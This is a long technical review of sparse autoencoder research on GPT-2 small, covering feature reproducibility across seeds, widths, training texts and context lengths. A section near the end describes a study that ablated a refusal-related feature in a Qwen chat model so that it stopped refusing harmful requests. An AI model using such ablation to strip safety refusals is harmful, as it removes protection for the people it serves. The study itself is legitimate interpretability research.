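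The meta-SAE explains 55% of the variance of the directions. Four picks from 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5% of a random vector of this length, so the large dictionary reuses common parts. But the unexplained 45% may well include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German-speaking scientists. BatchTopK would also use four meta-features per direction on average even if no feature could sensibly be divided, because the researchers set that number.

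Stronger evidence is that the meta-features resemble the features of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When the researchers replaced the meta-SAE's directions with the closest ones from such an SAE and retrained only the encoder, the reconstruction got only slightly worse. Large-dictionary features can therefore be approximated fairly well as sums of small-dictionary features. This does not show that GPT-2 builds "Einstein" from parts, or that the small dictionary, which lacks a "make sure" feature, has the more basic units.

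### Rare features in TopK dictionaries

A wider dictionary is useful mainly for its more specialised features, so it matters whether those features behave consistently. A feature that represents a meaning should usually stay active when someone expresses that meaning in other words. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used paraphrases to measure how often this happened in TopK SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small.

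When they increased width and k together, as people often do, the share for rare features fell from 65.0% to 58.5%. Common features stayed above 95%. It would be natural to blame the wider dictionary, but the researchers then trained every combination of three widths and three values of k, with three seeds each:

| Setting | Rare features that stay active |
|---|---|
| k = 32 | 64.5% |
| k = 64 | 59.1% |
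| k = 128 | 49.7% |
| Width 3,072 | 57.5% |
| Width 6,144 | 58.9% |
| Width 12,288 | 57.0% |

Each row averages over the other setting. Changing k makes a difference of 14.8 percentage points, while changing the width makes almost none. At a width of 12,288, the same increase in k lowered the reconstruction error from 1.35 to 0.89, so choosing k by reconstruction error alone would have meant picking the least reliable setting.

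The cause seems to be crowding at the cutoff, which Li also found important when tracing features between layers. With k at 128, the lowest-scoring active feature and the highest-scoring inactive one scored within 0.01 of each other in 54% of cases, compared with 10% at k = 32. A small change in wording can then swap them. Of the active features closest to the cutoff, 94% dropped out after a paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it. Adding a training term that keeps active features ranked above the closest inactive ones raised the figure for rare features by 8.8 points on new texts.

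Huang and colleagues call features "rare" if they fire on 0.5% to 5% of activations, though these are common features on Neuronpedia's scale. They leave out anything rarer because they had too few cases, which would have excluded the structured-data feature at layer 8, which fires on 0.069% of tokens. Their SAEs were also trained on only 10 million tokens, a thirtieth as many as Bloom's. More training did not help within that range. At the larger setting, the figure was 79.3% after 200,000 tokens and 58.5% after 10 million. These results don't show what it would be in OpenAI's dictionaries, which were trained for much longer. The researchers also acknowledge that some features track wording rather than meaning and should switch off when the wording changes.

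This study also has one of the few direct comparisons between layers. The researchers trained SAEs at seven depths and measured how well a feature's distance from the cutoff predicts whether a paraphrase will switch it off. The score, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.85 at layer 4, 0.80 at layer 7 and 0.75 at layer 11. Layer 8 had the lowest score, 0.73, which comes from a single training run and may be due to chance. The explanation holds at every depth they tried, but a study of layer 8 alone would have understated it.

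### Choosing a width for the task

Leask and colleagues recommend trying several SAE widths and choosing the one that suits the task. They do not conclude that SAEs are useless. On this view, dictionaries of different widths can all be correct, and the failure to find a canonical one matters only to people looking for a single correct set of features.

Their own tests support part of this. In sparse probing with a single feature, no width was best across the eight datasets, and accuracy did not rise steadily with width. Scores on TPP, which Chanin advises against using, tended to fall as width increased.

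The advice works well when the task has a measure of success that does not depend on the SAE. For example, someone classifying texts can choose a width on one set of texts and check the result on another. The advice helps much less with a claim such as "GPT-2 has a feature for X", because there is no score to choose by, and the researchers offer no method for picking a width in advance. Searching eight dictionaries and reporting the one with the most attractive feature makes the finding depend on width even more than using a single dictionary would.

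For claims of that kind, comparing several widths is more useful than choosing one. If a feature appears in the dictionaries with 6,144, 24,576 and 98,304 features, its existence does not depend on the width, though its exact boundaries may. Bloom's eight runs on GPT-2 small took just under 26 hours in total, which would cost about $13 at the hourly rate he gave for his earlier training, and anyone can now download the results. They cover only layer 8, so a researcher who wants to make the same check at another layer can compare OpenAI's two widths or train the rest.

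## Retraining with a different random seed

A public dictionary usually comes from a single training run. Each run starts from random weights, and a number called the random seed determines which ones. If someone repeats the training with the same model, text and settings but a different seed, any feature that does not reappear depended partly on chance.

Braun and colleagues changed the seed for some of their SAEs at layers 2, 6 and 10 of GPT-2 small, and described the training as robust. The seed also determined which texts the SAEs were trained on, so this was a slightly harder test than changing only the starting weights. But two runs can reach similar scores with different features, so finding out whether the features recur requires comparing them directly. Bloom's two runs of equal width at layer 8 can't be used to test the effect of the seed, because both used the same one.

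### How many features two runs share

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that two SAEs for an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B shared only about 30% of their 131,000 features. Two SAEs for a layer of the much smaller Pythia-160M, trained on the same text in the same order, shared 42% of their 32,768 features.

Feature 500 of one SAE need not correspond to feature 500 of another, so the researchers first had to match the features. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each feature of one SAE with exactly one feature of the other and maximizes the average cosine similarity of the pairs. They matched the encoder rows and the decoder directions separately. A feature counted as shared only if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

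Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine SAEs for the same Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in any one of them still had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of these unmatched features had good explanations. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1. Its assigned match in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words, and the similarity between the two was only 0.10. A convincing dashboard is therefore weak evidence that a feature would reappear with a different seed, and a single dictionary probably lacks some interpretable features that another run would have found.

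Earlier GPT-2 results showed much higher agreement, such as the 94% that Leask and colleagues reported. Paulo and Belrose point out that those earlier dictionaries were smaller and used an L1 penalty. In their comparison on GPT-2, SAEs with an L1 penalty also agreed more than TopK ones. On Pythia, agreement increased with longer training and decreased with larger k and wider dictionaries. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) also reports less agreement in wider dictionaries. Matches fell from 91.8% at 512 features to 54.5% at 32,768, though k doubled as well.

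Paulo and Belrose also learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. If a feature in that collection seems to persist from one layer to the next, the shared seed may be part of the reason.

### Ninety-six SAEs for one GPT-2 layer

Comparing two runs can show how much of a dictionary is reproducible, but it reveals little about any single feature. Gerasimov and colleagues therefore trained 96 TopK SAEs on the output of block 7 in GPT-2 small, the same vector that Bloom's layer 8 SAE and OpenAI's layer 7 SAE take as input. Each SAE had 16,384 features and k = 64, and was trained on a billion tokens of FineWeb, a collection of web text. All 96 received the activations in the same order, so only their starting weights differed.

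They took one SAE as the anchor and looked for each of its features in the other N = 95. If dᵢ is the feature's decoder direction, its estimated probability of reappearing is

p̂ᵢ = (number of other SAEs with a feature j where cos(dᵢ, dⱼ) ≥ 0.7) / N

A feature with a match in 57 of the 95 SAEs has a p̂ of 0.6. The average p̂ was about 0.75, with a large group of features near 1 and a smaller one near 0. The researchers called a feature stable if its p̂ was at least 0.95, which means a match in at least 91 SAEs, and unstable if its p̂ was at most 0.05, which means a match in no more than four.

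| | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the dictionary | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| Tokens on which a feature fires, on average | 0.18% | 0.44% |
| Explanations containing "substring" | 38.9% | 11.3% |
| Explanations containing "phrase" | 4.1% | 32.0% |
| Example | The substring "Tor" at the start of words | The phrase "so as to" and similar constructions |

The two rows about wording include only explanations that predicted the feature's activity reasonably well. Unstable features mostly concern spelling, such as prefixes and capital letters, while stable ones more often concern phrases, grammar or meaning. The difference is clear enough that GPT-5, given 100 labelled explanations as examples, sorted another 100 into the two groups with 88% accuracy without access to activations or decoder directions.

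Switching off stable features also worsened the reconstruction and the next-token loss far more than switching off unstable ones. The researchers compared random sets of each kind, making the unstable sets four times as large because unstable features fire less often. Going by the averages in the table, the unstable sets should have fired about 1.6 times as often in total as the stable sets, yet removing them changed both measures only slightly.

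### Different features, same subspace

A feature can be unstable without being noise. Suppose one run learns the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns features 1 to 3 of the six-feature dictionary in the first section: (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), (1/3, −2/3, 2/3) and (2/3, −1/3, −2/3). The highest cosine similarity between the two sets is 2/3, so at a threshold of 0.7 no feature has a match. Yet both sets span the same three-dimensional space and can rebuild the vector (5, 2, 4) exactly. The first run multiplies its directions by 5, 2 and 4 and adds them, and the second adds 6 times feature 1 and 3 times feature 2.

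Something similar seems to happen in GPT-2. Gerasimov and colleagues compared equally large samples of stable and unstable features and found that the unstable ones spread over about 500 effective dimensions out of 768, and the stable ones over about 620. The main directions of one SAE's unstable features also described the unstable features of other SAEs well, so the region these features occupied largely stayed the same from run to run even though the individual features changed.

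The researchers then built artificial activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs trained on these activations recovered the other 80 almost every time, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Crowding into a small subspace is enough to make features unstable, though the researchers acknowledge that this does not prove crowding causes every unstable feature in GPT-2.

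They also built a more reproducible dictionary by pooling the features of several runs, removing near-duplicates, keeping the 16,384 features that reappeared most often, and briefly training the result. It explained about as much variance as an ordinary SAE, but the method requires training several SAEs first.

### Depth, SAE design and an untrained model

Features in later layers of GPT-2 were more reproducible:

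| Layer | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 21.9% | 33.9% |
| 7 | 8.0% | 44.7% |
| 10 | 3.1% | 48.4% |

The figures for layer 7 differ from those of the main experiment, possibly because this comparison used fewer runs. Reconstruction quality follows the opposite trend across layers in Bloom's SAEs, which explain more of the variance at layer 4 than at layer 10. A good reconstruction score at an early layer therefore doesn't indicate that another run would find the same features.

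The SAE's design made an even larger difference. These results are all for layer 7 SAEs with 16,384 features. In a JumpReLU SAE, each feature has its own learned activation threshold.

| Design | L0 | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
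| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |

The L1 penalty nearly eliminated unstable features but worsened reconstruction. For TopK, the share of unstable features fell at first as training increased from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, then levelled off at about 8%. Training on text that the language model generated may also help, according to earlier work that Gerasimov and colleagues cite.

The researchers also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, much as Heap and colleagues had done with Pythia. Automated explanations of the features could still score highly, but very few features reappeared across seeds. Comparing SAEs trained with different seeds can therefore reveal a failure that explanation scores don't show.

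### The most important TopK features

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the most important features were less likely to reappear across seeds than features picked at random, although the results so far suggest that reproducible features are the important ones. They trained TopK SAEs with 3,072 features and k = 64 on the output of GPT-2's block 6, using five seeds. They defined a feature's importance as the increase in the model's loss when they set the feature to zero in the SAE's reconstruction. On average, about 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with an expected 27 or so for 50 features picked at random.

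The cause is massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions. Early MLP layers write them, and attention heads attend by default to the positions that carry them. In GPT-2 they occur mainly at the first position of a text. They are so large that a single direction, the first principal component (PC1), accounts for about 97% of the variance at this layer. When Delisle and Tan left out the first position, the leading direction's share dropped to 3.9%.

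A TopK SAE can reconstruct a direction like PC1 in many equally good ways. For example, suppose PC1 is the first axis and the activation is (12, 0, 0).

| Run | Active directions | Activations | Reconstruction | Sum of activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0) | 10 and 10 | (12, 0, 0) | 20 |
| B | (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8) | 10 and 10 | (12, 0, 0) | 20 |
| C | (1, 0, 0) | 12 | (12, 0, 0) | 12 |

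All three are exact, and training a TopK SAE with k = 2 does not favor any one of them. The features from run A have a cosine similarity of only 0.36 with those from run B, so none match.

The example also shows why such features look important. Removing the first feature of run A changes the reconstruction to (6, −8, 0). This halves its length along PC1, but also leaves −8 along the second axis, where the original activation was zero, because the first feature had been cancelling that part of the second. In GPT-2, removing only the parts at right angles to PC1 caused 97.5% as much damage as removing the top 50 features whole, one at a time. Much of these features' apparent importance therefore comes from disturbing a cancellation that the SAE created.

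The SAEs had about 65 features partly aligned with PC1. These made up roughly 2% of the live features but 94% of the top 50. Only about 3% of them reappeared in another run. At massive activations, they filled nearly all of the 64 available slots.

### The error behind a high score

PC1 also distorts the usual measure of reconstruction quality. Let w be its share of the variance. The squared error splits into a part along PC1 and a part at right angles to it, and so does the variance. The total fraction of variance unexplained is therefore a weighted average:

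total FVU = w × (FVU along PC1) + (1 − w) × (content FVU)

Content FVU is the share left unexplained of everything outside PC1. The SAEs rebuild PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero, and

content FVU ≈ total FVU / (1 − w)

For GPT-2, w is about 0.97 and the total FVU is about 0.4%, so the content FVU is roughly 0.4% / 0.03, or 13%. With less rounding (w = 0.9685 and a total FVU of 0.443%), the formula gives 14.1%, which matches Delisle and Tan's direct measurement. An SAE that explains 99.6% of the variance can therefore miss about a seventh of the variance outside one direction.

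They then checked dictionaries that other people had released, including two of OpenAI's for layer 8 of GPT-2. Content FVU was 10.9 times total FVU in the original activation space, but only 1.03 times after the normalisation that OpenAI's SAEs apply, which keeps the very long first-position vectors from dominating. In the normalised space, the dictionary with about 32,000 features left 17.7% of the variance unexplained in total and 18.2% outside PC1. Someone who evaluated these SAEs after converting the reconstructions back to the original scale would get a much lower total FVU, which would make the SAEs look better.

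The check did not cover Bloom's dictionaries, but his published score for layer 8 doesn't look inflated in this way. His SAE leaves 7.4% of the variance unexplained. If PC1 had held 97% of the variance in his calculation and his SAE had reconstructed it well, the unexplained share could not have exceeded 3%. His calculation probably gave the first position less weight.

### Why an L1 penalty restores agreement

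In the three-run example, an L1 penalty would break the tie in favor of run C, which needs activations that sum to only 12, while runs A and B need 20. When the decoder directions have length 1, the activations in any exact reconstruction must sum to at least the length of the vector, and they sum to exactly that length only if every active feature points the same way as the vector. TopK limits the number of active features but not the size of their activations.

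Delisle and Tan added an L1 penalty to TopK SAEs for GPT-2. At their strongest setting, the share of the top 50 features with a match in another run rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. L0 barely changed (64.0 to 63.5) and content FVU stayed at 13.9%, so the gain in agreement did not require poorer reconstruction. In Gerasimov and colleagues' results, switching from TopK to a plain ReLU design also increased agreement, but it made reconstruction worse.

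But the explanation is incomplete, because the penalised SAEs did not converge on one feature along PC1. The number of partly aligned features rose from 65 to about 1,300. They still made up 73% of the top 50, but now 72% of them recurred. The penalty apparently led the runs to the same complicated solution instead of the simple one in the example. Braun and colleagues had found 593 partly opposed features in their L1 SAE at layer 10, which fits this pattern.

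The right penalty strength also depends on the training set-up. In another group of runs with different settings, the same coefficient of 0.3 left an average of 0.05 active features per token, and the reconstruction was useless.

Agreement between runs also does not prove that the features are real units of GPT-2. The L1 penalty pushes every run toward small activations, which favors merging "blue" and "square" into one feature. If this bias leads to a wrong decomposition, all the runs may produce it.

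### Two repairs

Delisle and Tan propose one fix for people who train SAEs and another for people who download them. The first, called bypass, removes the PC1 component from every activation before it enters the SAE and adds it back to the SAE's output. The second leaves the SAE unchanged and drops features from the importance ranking if their squared cosine similarity with PC1 is at least 0.01. This excludes 2.3% of the live features in GPT-2.

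| GPT-2, top 50 features | Original ranking | PC1-aligned features excluded | Bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with a match in another run | 5.5% | 77.5% | 73.0% |
| Average rise in loss when one is removed | 0.097 | 0.013 | 0.014 |
| Successful edits on the John and Mary task | 0.4% | 12.3% | 9.9% |
| Retraining needed | — | No | Yes |

In the last test, the researchers chose five of the 50 features and copied their values from a sentence with a different answer. An edit succeeded if the model switched to that answer but did not switch when they copied values from a control sentence. The success rate was 12%, which is still low, but the original ranking had supplied almost nothing useful. Bypass also lowered the content error by 2.2% and the increase in spliced loss by 8%.

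An even simpler option for GPT-2 is to leave the first position out of the loss used to rank features by ablation. With this change and the same SAEs, 70% of the top 50 features had a match. This is worth trying before interpreting the top-ranked features.

### Are important features stable or not?

The two GPT-2 studies seem to contradict each other because they measured importance differently. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of features from large groups, which shows the typical effect of a stable or unstable feature. Delisle and Tan looked at the 50 most extreme features out of about 3,000. In their results, the match rate rises from 5.5% for the top 50 to 45.8% for the top 150 and 60.1% for the top 300, compared with 46.6% for the whole dictionary. Stable features can therefore matter more on average even if a few dozen unstable ones rank highest.

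The training set-ups also differed:

| | Gerasimov and colleagues | Delisle and Tan |
|---|---|---|
| Position in GPT-2 | Output of block 7 | Output of block 6 |
| Width | 16,384 | 3,072 |
| Training text | 1 billion tokens of FineWeb | 5 million tokens of WikiText, in short entries |
| Preprocessing | Scaled by the mean and standard deviation of a sample | Mean subtracted |
| Variance explained | 89.2% | 99.6% |

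The last row suggests that PC1 was much less dominant in the first study. If PC1 had accounted for 97% of the variance there and the SAEs had reconstructed it well, they could not have left 10.8% of the variance unexplained. The text may explain the difference, since short entries contain more first positions per thousand tokens, and the preprocessing may also have contributed.

The removal experiment supports the same conclusion. About 1,600 features were unstable in each of the larger SAEs. If 65 of them had been cancelling features like those Delisle and Tan describe, a random quarter of the unstable group would have included about 16, and removing those should have done visible damage. The greater width is a less likely explanation, because when the second study doubled the width, the number of such features barely changed, at 64. These are inferences from published figures. Ranking the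 features of the 96 SAEs by individual importance would settle the question, but nobody seems to have done it.

### Bloom's and OpenAI's dictionaries

Nobody has retrained the released dictionaries with new seeds and their exact original settings, so users have to reason from similar SAEs.

The closest evidence for Bloom's L1 set comes from ReLU SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues trained on the same vector as his layer 8 SAE. These SAEs had a similar L0 (62, against his 65), and only 0.3% of their features were unstable, so most features in his layer 8 dictionary would probably return under another seed. The inference is weaker for his early layers, because the results on depth come from TopK SAEs. He also trained on less than a third as much text, and shorter training tends to reduce agreement between seeds.

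OpenAI's TopK set is probably less reproducible. Its normalisation should prevent PC1 from dominating, so the reversal at the top of the importance ranking may be mild or absent, but ordinary TopK instability is likely to remain. Delisle and Tan checked only the set's reconstruction error, not whether its features recur. Gerasimov and colleagues found 6.6% of features unstable and 44.0% stable at layer 7 with 32,768 features, the width of OpenAI's smaller dictionaries. If the same shares held for OpenAI's SAE, about 2,200 of its features would return in almost no other run. A feature that seems to detect a prefix or a fragment of a word deserves more suspicion than one for a phrase.

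If a conclusion depends on a feature, a user can retrain the SAE with different random seeds and check whether the feature reappears. At the hourly rate Bloom gave, five new runs of his recipe would take 15 hours and cost about $7.50. A feature that reappears in only half of all runs has a 3% chance of reappearing in all five.

Two features can point in the same direction but fire on different inputs, so matching directions do not guarantee matching features. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested matched features in image models by removing a feature, removing its partner from another run, and comparing the changes in the model's output. The changes were similar for only 12% to 70% of pairs, depending on the model and SAE. Li gave every sampled feature a partner, however weak the match, so some failures were expected. But a rule that used only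 the features' directions to predict success required a decoder similarity of at least 0.96, far above the usual 0.7. Comparing what the two features add to the activations at their own layer predicted success better than comparing their directions did.

The little evidence for GPT-2 is more reassuring. Delisle and Tan took features chosen for switching a verb between singular and plural, and replaced them with their closest matches from another run. The success rate hardly changed (9.05% and 8.85%). The test covered only a handful of features with unusually close matches, so a user who finds a match at 0.75 should still run both features on the same text and compare where they fire.

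## The effect of the training text and the 128-token context

Bloom trained his SAEs on 128-token passages of OpenWebText, the usual stand-in for GPT-2's own training text. Neuronpedia's *0-RES-JB* page lists both settings. OpenWebText is now also used to train SAEs for models with no special connection to it. For example, *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) uses SAEs trained on OpenWebText for chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

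An SAE can learn a feature only from text that activates it. OpenWebText imitates WebText, which was collected from links on Reddit, so it probably contains little of what people rarely share as links, such as private messages. If GPT-2 has a direction for something that never comes up in the training text, the SAE will have no feature for it. It would be more troublesome if a subject got many features because it is common in the text, although GPT-2 makes little use of the distinctions between them. The dashboards are unlikely to reveal either problem, since their examples also come from OpenWebText.

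Bloom's SAEs were trained on 128-token passages, although GPT-2 can process 1,024 tokens at once. Their training data therefore included no activations from the last 896 positions, and none that depended on text more than 127 tokens earlier, such as a name from the start of a long article.

### A loss that Sam Marks could not reproduce

The 128-token limit mattered a great deal. In February 2024, Sam Marks commented on *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* that he had measured a much higher spliced loss than Bloom had. At first he thought the mistake was equally likely to be in his code or in Bloom's.

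Marks first suspected padding, the filler tokens that bring short texts up to a common length. A model predicts filler easily, so including it would make the loss look too good. Bloom replied that he used hardly any. Bloom put the chance of a simple bug at 80% and listed three possible causes, starting with the most likely: Marks was reading the wrong hook point, his test texts contained a lot of padding, or they came from a different dataset.

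Marks had already checked that his activations matched those from TransformerLens. He repeated the test on OpenWebText, and the loss at layer 1 was still very bad. Logan Riggs, who also tried to replicate the figures, got results closer to Bloom's. Marks thought that differences in padding and tokenization might explain the discrepancy.

At Marks's suggestion, Bloom then used his own code to run one of Marks's SAEs, which was trained on a Pythia model. The SAE performed badly until Bloom added the decoder bias to its input, which cancelled a subtraction in his code. He concluded that Marks's SAEs did not subtract the bias. Marks pointed to the line in Marks's code that does, and Bloom withdrew the explanation after finding that adding the bias helped only some of the SAEs.

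Riggs found that Marks's results differed from Bloom's because Bloom's SAEs got markedly worse beyond 128 tokens. Bloom had tested them on 128-token passages, while Marks had used passages of any length. When Marks limited his test to 128 tokens, he could reproduce Bloom's results.

Bloom's published losses were therefore correct, but only for short passages. Marks suggested also reporting the loss for longer texts, because on ordinary inputs "things will go off the rails pretty quickly". He found the problem because he had written his own evaluation code; anyone reusing Bloom's would have got the same good figures and missed it.

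Bloom added that the number of active features sometimes grows over the course of a prompt. If so, an SAE that only handles short passages can more easily be both sparse and accurate, so comparing its scores with those of an SAE trained on long passages would be unfair.

### Positions the SAE never saw

The likely cause is the way GPT-2 represents position, with a separate learned vector for each of its 1,024 positions. At layer 0, the residual stream is this vector plus the token's embedding, so there are only 50,257 × 1,024, or about 51 million, possible inputs. Chughtai and Lau (2024), in *Understanding positional features in layer 0 SAEs*, used this to examine how Bloom's layer 0 SAE responds to every token at every position.

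About 50 of the 24,576 features have been identified as position features. Most respond to a range of positions, probably because neighbouring position vectors are so similar that the sparsity penalty discourages a separate feature for each position.

Beyond position 128, both position features and token features go wrong. If t is the token's embedding, pₙ the vector for position n, e a feature's encoder row and c its bias (with the effect of b included), the feature's score before the ReLU is

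e · t + e · pₙ + c

Training can adjust e and c so that a feature for arrows stays off for other tokens at the first 128 positions. It has no influence on e · pₙ at later ones. Here is how this could go wrong, with invented numbers:

| Token and position | e · t | e · pₙ | c | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "->" at position 50 | 5 | 1 | −3 | 3 |
| "leep" at position 50 | 1 | 1 | −3 | 0 |
| "leep" at position 400 | 1 | 4 | −3 | 2 |

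Chughtai and Lau found a real case like this, in which an arrow feature fired on "leep" late in a text. Position features for much earlier positions became active again. The SAE's reconstruction error was larger than that of a random vector of similar length.

This explanation is convincing at layer 0, but at later layers the position vector is only a small part of an activation with a much larger norm, so other causes may contribute. The SAEs degrade most in the early layers. In the last layers, they still work fairly well up to about 200 tokens.

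Marks had also trained his Pythia SAEs on texts of at most 128 tokens, but the one he plotted did not fail beyond that length. He offered two possible reasons. Pythia uses rotary embeddings, which represent position by rotating vectors inside the attention heads, so no unfamiliar position vector enters the residual stream. His training texts also varied in length, with the shorter ones padded on the left, while Bloom's were all 128 tokens long.

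The first explanation fits the layer 0 findings. The second seems less likely to be enough, because varying the passage length up to 128 tokens would still not have exposed a GPT-2 SAE to any of the later position vectors. But Marks and Bloom used different models and training methods, and neither tested the two explanations separately. Training an SAE on Pythia with Bloom's fixed-length passages would be a simple way to test them separately.

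Position may affect features in other layers too. For the February 2025 post *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching*, Seonglae Cho plotted the average feature activation at each position in GPT-2 small. The averages rose and fell in two waves across the context, except at layers 1 to 3, where there were four. The pattern disappeared when Cho set the position vectors to zero or shuffled them. Cho suggested that a separate set of position features in the early layers might explain the doubling, but called this speculative.

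The standard sequence length for Cho's SAEs was 128 tokens, and according to the post, they were not trained on full sequences. Some of the pattern could therefore come from features misfiring at positions not seen in training. Removing the position vectors would also eliminate that effect, so the test cannot rule out this explanation.

### What to check with a 500-token document

In a document of 500 tokens, 373 tokens, or about three quarters, lie beyond the positions that Bloom's SAEs saw in training (the start-of-text marker takes up the first position). Using `x`, `f` and `x_hat` from the earlier example, a user can compare the two parts:

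```python
error = (x - x_hat).pow(2).sum(-1)[0]
active = (f > 0).sum(-1)[0].float()
print("trained positions:", error[1:128].mean(), active[1:128].mean())
print("later positions:  ", error[128:].mean(), active[128:].mean())
```

If the error and the number of active features are much higher at later positions, the features there are not safe to interpret. Users can't detect this from the model's output if they have switched on the error term, because GPT-2 then behaves normally even if the listed features are nonsense.

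One remedy is to split the document into overlapping windows of 127 tokens plus the start marker. If each window begins 64 tokens after the previous one, seven windows cover the document. The user keeps the whole first window and only the tokens after the first 63 in each later one, so every token kept from a later window has at least 63 tokens of context. GPT-2 processes each window without the rest of the document, so this method does not work for studying how it uses a name from 300 tokens earlier.

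For that, the user needs an SAE trained on longer passages. Braun and colleagues trained their dictionaries for layers 2, 6 and 10 on the full 1,024 tokens. OpenAI trained its June 2024 set on only 64 tokens at a time, so a more recent dictionary is not necessarily a safer choice. No one seems to have published a test of how that set behaves on longer texts. Even with every activation scaled to the same norm, those texts would contain position vectors that were absent from its training.

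Short passages remained common in 2025. *FaithfulSAE* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) used 128 tokens for GPT-2 small but 512 or 1,024 for the other models. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) used 1,024 tokens for a GPT-2 model with a dimension of 512. Its configuration samples 8,192 positions from a batch of 128 texts at each training step, or one position in 16. This exposes the SAE to late positions without training it on every token of each text.

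Chughtai and Lau suggest that a little more training on longer passages might repair Bloom's SAEs. They also note that the problem may not matter much for modern models, which no longer use position vectors of this kind.

### Training on different texts

Cho's post also has the broadest comparison of training texts for GPT-2 SAEs. It covers 73 SAEs, mostly at layer 8. The standard version was a TopK SAE with 12,288 features and k = 16, trained on OpenWebText. Cho changed the training text or another setting, then counted how many features had a closely matching decoder direction in the other SAE.

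The texts were OpenWebText, TinyStories (simple children's stories written by a language model), and two large mixed collections, the Pile and RedPajama. The table gives the results at 12,288 features:

| Difference between the two SAEs | Features with a match |
|---|---|
| Random seed | 55% to 56% |
| Design (TopK, BatchTopK or JumpReLU) | 43% to 60% |
| Value of k (16, 32 or 64) | 33% to 56% |
| Text: Pile or RedPajama | 29% |
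| Text: OpenWebText or RedPajama | 24% |
| Text: OpenWebText or TinyStories | 15% |
| Text: Pile or TinyStories | 11% |
| Text: RedPajama or TinyStories | 6% |

Changing the text mattered more than changing any other setting in the table. Even the SAEs trained on OpenWebText and RedPajama had fewer than half as many matching features as two SAEs trained with different seeds. The RedPajama and Pile SAEs shared a seed with the standard version, so all three probably started from the same weights. That should have made matches more likely, so the true effect of the text may be larger.

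The result has some weaknesses. Cho trained only one SAE on RedPajama and one on the Pile. Cho also let several features match the same partner, which can inflate the percentages, although this applies to every row. Training may also not have converged, since only about 70% of features matched between 100 million and 400 million tokens of a single run.

An SAE can have a low match rate and still work on other texts. SAEs trained on one kind of web text reconstructed other kinds fairly well, although the squared error and the increase in the model's loss were two to three times as high as on the kind they were trained on. The TinyStories SAEs did worse. Like SAEs trained with different seeds, SAEs trained on different texts can apparently describe much the same activations using different features.

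Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the features suit a new text. For example, *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (2026) applied Bloom's layer 6 SAE to a synthetic mixture of subjects without retraining it. If some features form a group in that mixture, the grouping may depend on how the SAE learned to divide up those subjects when it was trained on OpenWebText.

### The refusal direction in a chat model

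Matching rates do not measure whether the missing features matter. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) looked for one that does, a feature for refusing requests. They used Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat rather than GPT-2, which is not a chat model and was not trained to refuse requests.

Earlier research had found a "refusal direction" in chat models, the average difference between activations at the end of harmful and harmless requests. The researchers computed it from 64 pairs of requests. They then trained two SAEs with identical settings, each with 32,768 features and 400 million tokens of training text. One was trained on the Pile and the other on real chatbot conversations.

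| Training text | Variance explained on conversations | Variance explained on the Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 81.2% | 74.2% |
| Pile | 75.4% | 80.8% |

Each SAE did about six percentage points better on the kind of text it was trained on. The difference was much greater for the refusal direction. A single feature from the conversation SAE approximated it better than 32 features from the Pile SAE combined.

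The features also had different meanings. In the conversation SAE, the feature closest to the refusal direction fired at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. Its counterpart in the Pile SAE often fired on words such as "bomb", wherever they appeared. The researchers removed each feature's direction from the model and tested the resulting model on 100 harmful requests. Removing the conversation SAE's feature prevented refusals more effectively.

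They suggest that general talk of harm is common in the Pile but harmful instructions are rare, so an SAE of limited width is unlikely to learn a separate feature for the instructions. The choice of text mattered more than the choice of model. An SAE trained on conversations, using activations from the version of Qwen without chat training, still reconstructed the refusal direction better than the Pile SAE did.

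Each text had only one SAE, so chance may have affected the size of the gap, but several different measurements favoured the conversation SAE. Users of GPT-2 SAEs can expect a similar problem with subjects that are rare in OpenWebText. If an SAE has only a vague feature for such a subject, GPT-2 itself may still represent the subject more precisely.

### Text that GPT-2 writes itself

Cho and colleagues avoided choosing a training text by having each model generate its own, given only its start-of-text marker. They suspected that text unlike anything a model has learned leads to features that reflect the text more than the model. GPT-2 small generated about 111 million tokens this way, covering 99.8% of its vocabulary.

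They then trained TopK SAEs with 12,288 features at layer 8 on the generated text and on two web collections, using two seeds for each:

| Result for GPT-2 small | Generated text | Pile | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features shared between seeds | 52.6% | 54.1% | 52.1% |
| "Fake" features, average per SAE | 14 | 14.5 | 19.5 |
| Accuracy on film reviews | 77.5% | 75.0% | 77.2% |
| Accuracy on grammatical acceptability | 70.8% | 69.1% | 69.9% |
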